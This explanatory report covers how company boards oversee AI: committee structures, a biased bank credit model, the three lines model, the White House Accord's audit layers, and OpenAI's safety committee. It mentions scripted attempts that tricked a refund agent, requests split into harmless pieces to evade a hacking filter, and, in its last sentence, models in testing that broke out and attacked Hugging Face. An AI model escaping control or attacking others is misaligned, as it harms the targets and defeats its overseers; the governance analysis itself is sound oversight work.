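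Survey data come from directors themselves, so they don't depend on what companies disclose. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, more than 62% of directors said their full boards set aside agenda time for AI. This suggests that many boards discuss AI without making a committee responsible for it. But the directors were describing their own diligence, and those who answer a governance survey may be more attentive than those who don't.

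### The full board

The full board sees the company's strategy and budget, the CEO's account of how AI fits into them, and a summary from each committee. It can make any decision that company law leaves to directors, including replacing the CEO. This makes it best placed to handle mission risk, because resolving a conflict between a company's purpose and its revenue often means changing the strategy. The full board also has the best overall view of financial exposure, since it approves the largest commitments.

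The full board is much worse at detail. Ten directors with an hour for AI will not read a 60-page test report, and each can assume that a colleague has. They can easily miss ordinary enterprise risks, such as a customer service tool that reveals account details to the wrong people. The CEO also normally sits on the board, so a safety lead who doubts the CEO's launch plan may have to say so with the CEO present.

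The full board can reasonably oversee AI at a company that uses little of it, or at a small AI developer whose board meetings are mostly about AI. At companies between these extremes, a committee needs to review the material before the full board discusses it.

### The audit committee

An audit committee receives the draft accounts, reports from internal and outside auditors, and usually updates on legal compliance. It can choose and dismiss the outside auditor, and hire its own lawyers and experts at the company's expense. The NYSE requires it to meet the internal auditors separately from management. The committee can't normally stop a product, but it can ask the full board to do so.

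An audit committee can readily see from its papers any financial exposure that has reached the accounts. For example, it might question why a company spreads the cost of its AI chips over six years when engineers expect to replace them after three. It is also well placed to notice that staff are ignoring a rule.

Boards probably choose the audit committee partly because they think of AI as a data security problem. For PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, about 600 directors of American public companies picked up to three AI risks that most concerned them. Of these directors, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, while 44% chose large investments without clear returns and 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs. The audit committee already oversaw cybersecurity at 78% of the companies in EY's sample, so giving it AI as well must have seemed natural.

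But many AI risks have nothing to do with security. A lending model can work exactly as its designers intended and still treat some applicants unfairly. Henderson adds that an audit committee's focus on risk may lead it to neglect AI strategy. A retailer's most expensive mistake might be adopting AI two years after its competitors, which an auditor's report would not show.

Audit committees also tend to overlook mission risk. American law requires them to set up a channel for employees' complaints about accounting, but it does not require them to hear an engineer's complaint that a model is unsafe. A board that relies on its audit committee to oversee AI should extend the channel to cover such complaints.

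### Risk and technology committees

The Federal Reserve requires bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets to have a risk committee. These committees are less common at other companies. In EY's review, 13% of companies disclosed that a risk committee oversaw cybersecurity, and 11% that a technology committee did. These figures are a rough guide to how few large companies use either committee for subjects like cybersecurity.

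A risk committee hears mainly from the chief risk officer. It receives extracts from the risk register, reports on breached limits, and forecasts of how the company would cope with a crisis. It can usually approve risk policies, and often recommends the company's risk appetite to the full board. It sees enterprise risk best because its papers cover a faulty AI tool, a supplier's bankruptcy, and a lawsuit together.

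Because these papers measure harm to the company, they understate mission risks such as a model helping someone make a weapon. A risk committee may also hear little about whether the company's AI spending will pay off.

A technology committee is better equipped to answer that question. It reads research plans, proposals from the chief technology officer and progress reports on large projects, and it usually advises the board on the biggest technology purchases. Its members may have enough experience to challenge a forecast that an AI tool will halve the cost of customer support. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the share of boards with a technology committee rose from 8% in 2019 to 13% in 2025.

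The main disadvantage of a technology committee is that it depends for information on the people who want to buy or build the technology. Bias complaints and regulators' letters go to the legal department, which may report to a different committee, so the technology committee can approve a system without learning that the law limits its use.

Pat Niemann, who leads EY's forum for audit committees, reports that companies describe AI duties more fully when they give them to a committee other than audit, such as technology or nominating and governance. These committees are also more likely to have the duties in their charters. This is some evidence that they take AI more seriously, but it may also reflect how charters are written. An audit committee's charter already covers risk in general terms, so its lawyers may see no need to add AI, while a technology committee needs explicit wording to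 have any authority over AI.

### A committee for AI or safety

A board can also create a committee that deals only with AI or safety. Such committees seem to be rare, and EY's breakdown has no separate category for them. At a frontier developer, the committee would receive the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, along with reports on serious incidents and on whether staff followed the safety framework. These committees vary in power more than any other type of board committee. Some can only advise, while the one at the OpenAI Foundation can require the company to halt a release.

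A dedicated safety committee is the most likely committee to notice mission risk, because it does not have to spend meeting time on the quarterly accounts. It also creates a record of what directors heard about safety, and a similar record helped Boeing's directors defeat an oversight claim in 2026.

A safety committee tends to overlook financial risk. Its members may not know that a delayed launch would breach a large contract or leave the company short of cash. A committee that ignores the cost of delay will struggle to persuade the rest of the board, unless its charter lets it act alone. Some people would still call this an advantage because it keeps commercial pressure out of the safety decision. The other directors may also stop asking about safety because they think the committee is handling it.

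Most deployers do not need a permanent AI committee, because many of their AI questions are about privacy, purchasing or employment, which other committees already handle. EY suggests considering a temporary working group instead, which seems sensible for a company in the middle of a large purchase or a change of strategy.

Little evidence shows which arrangement prevents the most harm, so for now boards have to choose based on which risk would be worst for the company to miss. At a frontier developer, that is arguably mission risk, which favours a safety committee with power to stop a release. At most other companies, an existing audit or risk committee can oversee AI adequately if the full board discusses it at least once a year.

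### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX

Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, agreeing to designate an independent board committee to oversee reports from their internal and external auditors on AI controls. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the commitment is voluntary. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

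On 3 December 2026 the White House said that the companies would aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (xAI's parent) do not appear to have announced by then which committees they would use, but their existing structures suggest some likely choices.

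Alphabet would most likely assign AI oversight to its audit and compliance committee, whose charter covers many risks, including privacy, security, human rights and reputation. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI oversight to that charter, which the board had also opposed. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes, so the result is weak evidence of what other shareholders wanted.

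At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems. These councils are likely to have more technical knowledge than any board committee, and under DeepMind's safety framework such bodies can decide whether safeguards are good enough for a release. But their members are executives and staff, who ultimately answer to Alphabet's chief executive, so neither council would satisfy the Accord, which calls for a committee of the board. A board committee could still use them, for instance by asking to see every case in which a council was divided or management overruled its advice.

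Microsoft divided oversight differently years before the Accord. Its board gave responsible AI to a committee that deals with environmental, social and public policy matters, while its audit committee oversees cybersecurity. The policy committee is more likely than an audit committee to ask how AI affects people outside the company. But an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is a problem of both security and responsible AI, so it falls to both committees, and Microsoft's directors need a rule for which one leads.

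Meta's audit and risk oversight committee is the obvious one to designate under the Accord. The company's privacy committee offers an unusual precedent for protecting committee members from removal. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which had accused the company, then called Facebook, of deceiving users about their data, required it to create an independent privacy committee whose members only a supermajority could remove. This protection matters because Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder, and could otherwise replace directors who opposed him. The committee that Meta designates under the Accord has no similar protection unless the company adds it voluntarily.

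Nvidia has traditionally had only three committees, for audit, pay, and nominations and governance. It will probably assign AI oversight to its audit committee or create a new committee. Unlike the other signatories, Nvidia earns most of its money from chips rather than models, so an audit committee there might reasonably spend more time on export controls than on what the company's own models can do.

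SpaceX's directors oversee rockets and satellites as well as AI, so a line about AI in a general charter could easily be overlooked. Elon Musk controls the company, and stock exchange rules don't require a majority of independent directors when one shareholder holds more than half the votes. The rules still require a fully independent audit committee, so using that committee is the easiest way to meet the Accord's requirement at SpaceX, as it is at Meta.

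If signatories use the exchanges' definition of independence, each could comply by adding AI oversight to its audit committee's duties. This would be quick, and the committee would know how to question an auditor. But audit committees have little experience judging whether a model's safeguards work. A charter that lets the committee hire its own technical adviser and call in the safety lead without the chief executive's permission would help more than renaming the committee.

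### A bank buys a credit model

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets licenses a model to decide personal loan applications, at $4 million a year for five years. The board has technology, risk and audit committees, but their charters do not mention AI, so the bank's managers divide oversight of the model among the committees by subject.

| Question | Committee | What its members read |
|---|---|---|
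| Is the model worth its cost? | Technology | Licence fee and forecast savings |
| Does it discriminate against some applicants? | Risk | Approval rates by group, from tests before launch |
| What happens if the supplier fails or raises its price? | Technology | Contract terms and record of outages |
| How does it affect the accounts? | Audit | Estimate of losses on the bank's loans |

Nothing goes wrong until March, when the supplier retrains the model. The technology committee's quarterly report lists this as a routine software update. The risk committee's papers covered only the version that the bank bought, and nobody repeats the tests. The new version approves 52% of applicants from one ethnic group, down from 61%, although their finances have not changed. The bank finds out in October, when rejected customers complain. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, so the bank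 may face regulatory action as well as a lawsuit.

The update also causes the model to approve more people with unstable incomes. More borrowers will default, so the bank should set aside more money for losses. The audit committee doesn't know this, because the loss estimate it reads is still based on the old pattern of approvals. The supplier's update has created legal, financial and operational problems, but the only directors who heard about it thought it was maintenance.

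The committees also duplicate work. The risk committee wants to know how accurately the model predicts defaults, because bad predictions mean bad loans. The audit committee asks this too, because the predictions feed into the accounts. Two teams prepare separate papers. One predicts that 3.1% of borrowers will default, and the other, which uses later data, predicts 3.6%. Neither committee sees the other's paper, so no director asks about the difference.

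When the complaints arrive, the chief risk officer wants to suspend the model. The head of lending objects that this would cost $2 million a week. No committee has clear authority to decide, and the next board meeting is seven weeks away.

The board could settle most of this by changing the risk committee's charter. It could make the committee responsible for any AI system that decides who gets credit, whatever the system costs. Companies often use spending limits to decide which purchases directors see, but a model that cost $100,000 a year could discriminate just as badly as this one. The charter could also require staff to repeat the discrimination tests after each update and report the results before the bank uses the new version, and it could let the committee suspend a model between board meetings.

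The audit committee would remain responsible for the accounts. NYSE rules also require it to discuss risk policies even when a risk committee does the detailed work, so some overlap is unavoidable. The board can limit the overlap by having one team test the model's accuracy and send both committees the same report, with a note on how the results affect the accounts. A director who sits on both committees could check that their conclusions are compatible.

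The technology committee would still review the price and the supplier's reliability, but it would have to tell the risk committee about any planned change to the model. This requirement may annoy managers who want quick updates, and it could overload the risk committee if the bank buys dozens of such systems. The risk committee could then delegate small updates to the chief risk officer and define "small" in writing.

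However, a charter binds only the bank. The supplier could retrain the model without telling anyone, and nothing would trigger the new testing rule. The bank needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every update and lets the bank keep the old version while staff run the tests. If the supplier refuses these terms, the risk committee should know before the bank signs.

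## How AI governance staff check systems and report to the board

The bank's risk committee knew nothing about the biased credit model because no employee had tested the new version. A board can decide which directors should hear about a problem, but staff have to find it first, and someone has to report it. Many large companies divide this work using the three lines model.

The origin of the three lines of defense model is uncertain, but *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

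### A refund agent and the three lines

A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI agent to handle 1,000,000 refunds a year. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to pay, within limits that staff have set.

The customer service team is the first line. It writes the agent's instructions, makes the agent pass any claim above $500 to a person, watches the daily total of refunds and can switch the agent off. The team manages the risk because it is closest to the agent and can act fastest. It also has the most reason to understate the risk, since the agent saves money and the head of customer service has a cost target to meet.

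Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They might require the team to test every change to the agent on 1,000 old cases before releasing it to customers, and help the team work out what consumer law requires. They also challenge what the team tells them. If customer service reports that the agent is right 99.8% of the time, a compliance officer should ask how the team knows. Perhaps the figure counts only the errors customers complained about, and customers who receive too much money rarely complain. The officer could then have her own staff check a random sample of cases.

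Internal audit is the third line. Its auditors don't run the agent or write its rules. They might pick 40 changes from the past year and ask for the test results for each. If results exist for only 31, customer service skipped the test for almost a quarter of the sampled changes, and compliance failed to notice.

The model has well-known weaknesses. Schuett reports that second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the first line and may not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. The layers can also create false confidence, because each group may assume that another has caught the problem. At the retailer, auditors who see a signed test record might never ask whether the 1,000 old cases included the kinds of fraud customers attempt now.

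Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence is a survey of heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, which covers only internal audit. In the survey, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did. This evidence is weak because an audit may reassure managers without making anything safer. The case for the model is mostly common sense, because a company that assigns each job to a named group can at least see which jobs nobody is doing.

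### Why internal audit has two bosses

The head of internal audit usually reports to the board's audit committee and to an executive, often the chief executive. The committee approves the audit plan, receives the findings and should have the final say on hiring, paying and dismissing the head of audit. The executive deals with everyday matters such as expenses and access to computer systems.

Schuett argues that outside directors need an independent ally inside the company because they depend on executives for most of their information. Auditors also benefit from reporting to an executive. Without executives' cooperation, they may wait weeks for a password, and executives can order the fixes that auditors recommend.

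Safety staff may be able to reach the board only through an executive. At the retailer, a tester finds that 12 of 200 scripted attempts persuaded the agent to refund a purchase that never happened, and that nobody knows how to prevent it. She reports to the head of customer service, who wants to launch the agent in a second country next month. He tells the chief executive that the agent has some weaknesses and that the team is working on them, and the board's papers show this only as an amber dot.

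Nobody has lied, but the directors don't hear about the number, the lack of a fix, or the tester's view that the launch should wait. The head of customer service also sets the tester's pay and decides whether her findings delay his own project. A tester in that position may start to test less thoroughly. Directors would find this harder to detect than a softened report, because there would be no original document to compare with the summary.

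A company can reduce the problem by sending safety findings to the executive and a board committee at the same time. The executive can reply to the findings but can't edit them. The committee can also meet the head of safety regularly without other executives present, so that a private meeting doesn't look like an emergency. Schuett similarly proposes that the chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

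If safety staff can report directly to the board, product teams may stop showing them early work, even though early advice is often the most useful. Limiting direct reporting to completed tests, serious incidents and unresolved disagreements would probably preserve most of the teams' candour.

### Applying the model to AI developers

AI developers were slow to adopt the three lines model. In 2022, Schuett observed that large technology companies seemed to have internal audit teams, but that these often neglected AI's risks to society. Laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not appear to use the model.

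He proposed that the people who build AI should form the first line. The lead researcher on a project or the manager of a product would be responsible for its risks, as would their superiors, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. He advised against splitting the top responsibility between several executives because that dilutes it.

In Schuett's second line, a chief risk officer would lead a risk team, alongside legal and compliance staff. Schuett thought developers should arguably avoid giving this role to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely saw risk management as their job. This advice is now outdated for frontier developers, because their safety teams run tests that release decisions depend on, and few lawyers or risk managers could challenge the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer review this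 kind of evidence.

A safety team that builds a model's safeguards can't independently judge whether they work. A developer could put the people who build safeguards in the first line and the people who try to break those safeguards in the second, with each group reporting to a different executive.

For the third line, Schuett suggested that large companies assign some of their existing auditors to AI, and that laboratories without an audit team give the job to at least one person. Besides checking compliance, these auditors could bring in a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to see whether the first two lines had missed any risks. They could also look for loopholes, such as a way for researchers to avoid a review that company policy requires.

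In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) distinguishes internal audit from other checks by a company's own employees. A developer that tests its model for hacking skills has not conducted an internal audit if the testers answer to the head of research. He expects an internal audit team to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He concedes that the team would slow the company down, that senior management could capture it and that its value would depend on how good its auditors are. Capture seems the most serious of these problems at a company whose founder also controls the board, since the auditors would have no independent directors to turn to.

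Auditors also have to choose what to examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three kinds of audit:

- **Model audits** might check whether a test for dangerous capabilities reflects how the model really behaves. They give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce experts, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways to trick the model.
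- **System audits** might check whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or whether staff would notice someone misusing it. They cost less, and their results last longer.
- **Governance audits** might check whether an executive can override a failed safety test without telling the board. They cost the least and stay valid the longest, but they reveal little about the model itself.

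Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a yearly model audit would miss most of them. Outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, already examine some models. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, so a new internal audit team would probably add the most by checking this first.

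They see advantages in employing a head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head of audit could read the most sensitive material, such as source code, while the specialists saw less of it or worked in a secure room. Auditors can do a better job with more access, but each extra person with access makes a leak more likely.

### What the White House Accord promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, resembles the three lines model. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of "controls and audits".

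| Layer | What each company promised | Closest part of the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking | First line |
| 2 | An internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Second line and internal audit combined |
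| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | External auditors, who are outside the three lines |
| 4 | An independent board committee to oversee the work, receive reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Board of directors |

The second layer fits the model badly. The board committee receives reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests the internal team is a form of internal audit. But the team must also make sure the company fixes problems, and an auditor who manages fixes is checking her own work. No layer clearly provides for staff who set rules and challenge engineers before a launch. A company that wants both internal audit and staff in that role should create two teams.

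The fourth layer is stronger. Under the text, the committee hears from both the auditors and the teams that operate the controls, so the chief executive should not be its only source of information.

The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. According to Business Standard, it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, ask it to review only two of them, and still claim to have kept the promise, as could a developer that gave an unconnected firm full access.

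Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but anyone can confirm these gaps by reading the text. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties, and state in their reports what they did not examine.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" further weakens the promise. Evaluators know how to attack a model, while auditors know how to test whether a company follows its procedures. Desai points out that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A developer could satisfy the third layer with an evaluator who tests how well its monitoring works but never checks whether managers act on the alerts.

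A company faces no penalty for breaking the Accord. Trump called it morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The four layers also don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings, so outsiders may never learn of a breach. A company that falsely claimed to comply could perhaps be sued for misleading investors or customers.

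The companies agreed on deadlines for some of this work when they met administration officials on 3 December 2026. Reuters reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. This order is odd because an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist.

TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same meeting, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards to audit their controls. Common standards would make the audits easier to compare, but if the Forum writes them, the companies will be setting the criteria for passing their own audits.

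The signatories accepted that the government might eventually turn the four layers into law. A federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force's report, due around the start of February 2027, may show whether the administration is interested in binding rules. The law firm describes the approach so far as light.

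### European, banking and state rules

The eighth commitment of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign the code to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers must also define and document who assesses whether their risk processes work, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

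A developer can meet this commitment with an arrangement much like the three lines model. The executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit or someone similar checks whether the process works, and a board committee or another independent body oversees it. Separating building from monitoring would help someone like the retailer's tester, but the Accord has no equivalent separation.

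The Code is voluntary and lets developers decide how much of the checking outsiders do. However, signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta, which signed the Accord, refused to sign the Code in 2025.

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. It called for "effective challenge", meaning review by people with enough competence, incentive and influence to get a model changed. A compliance officer may understand a model but lack the influence to delay its launch, or lack the right incentive because their bonus depends on the launch.

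The regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new version still covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model, but it would not cover an agent like the retailer's. Banks should probably apply the same principles to agents anyway, because an agent that can move money may do damage faster than a model that only produces a score.

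Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors. A register helps people find out who does this work and complain about misconduct, but registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

The Illinois law matters more to directors because it legally requires an audit that was previously only promised. As with SB 53, directors who knowingly let their company break the law could face an oversight claim.

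### What a useful board report contains

Good checks are of little use to directors if the report is vague. A quarterly AI report can usually fit on two or three pages, with the test results available to any director who wants them. The table shows how the retailer might report after a serious fault in its refund agent.

| Part of the report | Entry that tells directors little | Entry they can use |
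|---|---|---|
| Inventory of systems | AI is in use across the business | 34 systems, of which 3 can pay money or refuse a customer; staff found 2 unregistered systems this quarter |
| Breaches of risk appetite | Overall risk is acceptable | The board's limit is a $100,000 loss from any one fault; the refund agent lost about $493,000 in May |
| Incidents | One service issue, now resolved | The fault began at 6 p.m. on Friday; staff switched the agent off at 6 p.m. on Monday |
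| Overdue fixes | Repairs are on track | The automatic shut-off was due on 1 March and is 94 days late; the head of customer service is responsible |
| Dissent | (No entry) | The chief risk officer wanted the agent to stay off until the shut-off worked; the chief executive overruled her |

The inventory should describe what each system can do, because the number of systems doesn't show how dangerous they are. An assistant that drafts advertisements and an agent that pays customers each count as one system. The number of systems that staff discovered by accident is also useful, because a rise suggests that employees are adopting AI faster than the company can check it.

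For each overdue fix, the report should give the original deadline, because managers who move the deadline each quarter can otherwise report that every fix is on time. The report should also name the person responsible and state what the company is doing about the risk in the meantime.

Companies probably omit dissent more often than anything else on the list. Executives like to bring the board a single recommendation, and a staff member who lost an argument may not want to reopen it in front of directors. But directors need to know when the chief risk officer opposed a decision, even if the chief executive was right. The report can state the disagreement in two sentences, one written by each side. If no dissent appears for two years, the directors should ask the chief risk officer about it in private.

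Risk staff should write the report, because the team that runs a system has an interest in making it look good. Internal audit can check a few entries each quarter against the underlying records. A frank report can protect directors who act on it, as the 2026 Boeing case showed, though a company's lawyers may worry that it would also help shareholders who sue.

### How an average error rate can mislead

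In a normal year, the retailer's agent gets 0.2% of its 1,000,000 refunds wrong. Those 2,000 mistakes cost $150 each, or $300,000 in total.

One Friday evening in May, an update removes the step in which the agent checks whether a customer has returned the goods. Over the next three days, the agent handles about 8,200 refunds and gets 40% of them wrong. Those roughly 3,300 mistakes cost about $493,000, more than the retailer loses in a normal year.

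The average error rate barely shows this. If the agent performs normally for the other 362 days, its error rate for the year is about 0.53%. The head of customer service could truthfully tell the board that the agent was right more than 99% of the time. The figure looks worse over shorter periods:

| Period that includes the fault | Share of refunds that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Year | 0.53% |
| Quarter | 1.5% |
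| Seven days | 17% |
| The three days of the fault | 40% |

An agent that got 0.53% of its refunds wrong every day would have the same yearly average and the same cost, about $791,000. Directors who see only the average can't tell steady mistakes like these from a sudden fault. The retailer would need better instructions or a better model to reduce steady mistakes, but to limit sudden faults it would need to test updates and have a faster way to switch the agent off.

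An average error rate can also hide which customers the mistakes affect. In the normal year, 5% of the refund requests might come from customers who write in Spanish. If the agent gets 3% of those wrong, those requests account for 1,500 of the 2,000 mistakes, and the error rate for everyone else is about 0.05%. The overall rate is still 0.2%, but customers who write in Spanish are nearly 60 times as likely to get the wrong result, and the company may be breaking discrimination law.

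Sampling helps only if staff review the results soon enough. If they check 500 random refunds each month, they would expect to find about one mistake in a normal month and about 20 in May. The increase would be obvious, but staff who review the sample at the end of the month would learn of the fault long after the refunds had gone out.

The board therefore needs to see the worst day and the largest loss from a single fault, as well as the average. It can also set a limit on that loss without knowing how the agent works. The May fault cost about $6,800 an hour, so to keep the loss below $100,000, staff would have had to stop the agent within about 14 hours. If a future fault made every refund wrong, it would cost about $17,000 an hour, and staff would have less than six hours. A team that works only on weekdays can't meet that limit, so the retailer must either pay someone to watch the agent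 at weekends or build an automatic shut-off.

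## OpenAI: a nonprofit committee that can halt a release

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can make the company hold back a model that management wants to release. The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. At other companies, a board committee that receives an honest report usually still has to persuade the other directors, and then the chief executive, before anything changes.

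### The 2023 dismissal and the first committee

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave few details in public. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

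The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and investors. Delaying a single model is a much smaller step, and employees are unlikely to resign over it. Directors can therefore use that power more easily, though it doesn't help them if their real complaint is about the chief executive.

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior technical employees, among them the heads of security and safety systems (OpenAI, 2024), so the committee was largely reviewing its own members' work. It could only make recommendations to the full board.

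Four months later, the board rebuilt the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four outside directors as members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

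### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The Delaware attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Under pressure from both, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms.

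The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

This control doesn't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake in the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put that stake at about 26%, then worth $130 billion. New investors may have reduced it to about 22% in March 2026, but the Foundation's votes stayed the same.

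On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's PBC must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders or any other interest. They may not weigh the sales lost by delaying a release against the danger to the public, which the directors of an ordinary PBC could do.

The mission-only rule keeps shareholders' interests out of safety decisions, but directors can still treat commercial strength as a means to the mission. A director might sincerely believe that AGI will benefit humanity only if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and therefore that an expensive delay harms the mission. OpenAI's leaders do worry about falling behind. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which the company wrote that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026 had hurt its competitive position, and called for shared standards so that cautious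 developers would not be at a disadvantage.

The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. A board resolution of September 2024 lets it oversee the safety of model development and deployment across the whole group. The agreement also requires the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

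The committee's chair cannot be a director of the PBC. He can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the same papers as its directors. He should therefore know more about the financial effects of a delay than members of a safety committee usually do, even though he is not allowed to treat shareholders' losses as a reason against delaying.

The PBC's board must have its own audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees, all made up of independent directors. The audit and risk committee therefore has the main responsibility for financial exposure, and the Foundation's SSC for mission risk. Enterprise risk isn't clearly assigned to either, and the agreement contains no rule for which committee leads when a problem concerns both.

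### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's main rules for releases are in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. Under the framework, staff test each new frontier model for three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI systems without people. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

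The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the test results. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to management. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. The SSC can review that decision, and the 2025 agreements let it impose safeguards or stop the release.

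For example, staff might find that a model has High hacking ability and add a filter that blocks requests for attack code. The advisory group sees that the filter stopped 98% of such requests in tests and recommends release, and management agrees. The SSC then asks whether the tests included requests that users had split into harmless-looking pieces. If not, the committee can hold the model back until staff run that test.

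The committee reviews a release last, when the launch date is close, and everyone who prepared the evidence works for the chief executive. It considers a question only if the staff raised it or its own members know enough to raise it, so Kolter's technical background matters as much as his legal authority.

The process may also be less fixed than the framework suggests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says staff "may" take such decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, with the SSC overseeing them. That wording seems to allow some decisions to bypass the group.

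In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, called it a watered-down version of the first. The table reflects the coalition's reading of the two documents.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
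|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Company policy | Breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |
| A model that reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | No such role for the group |
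| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Mostly not covered |

A company has an obvious reason to put fewer promises in the document that regulators can enforce. As a result, OpenAI's stricter commitments have weaker legal backing. If SB 53 widens directors' oversight duty, it does so only for the commitments in the narrower framework. The gap over internal models is the most worrying, because the models that broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were still in testing.

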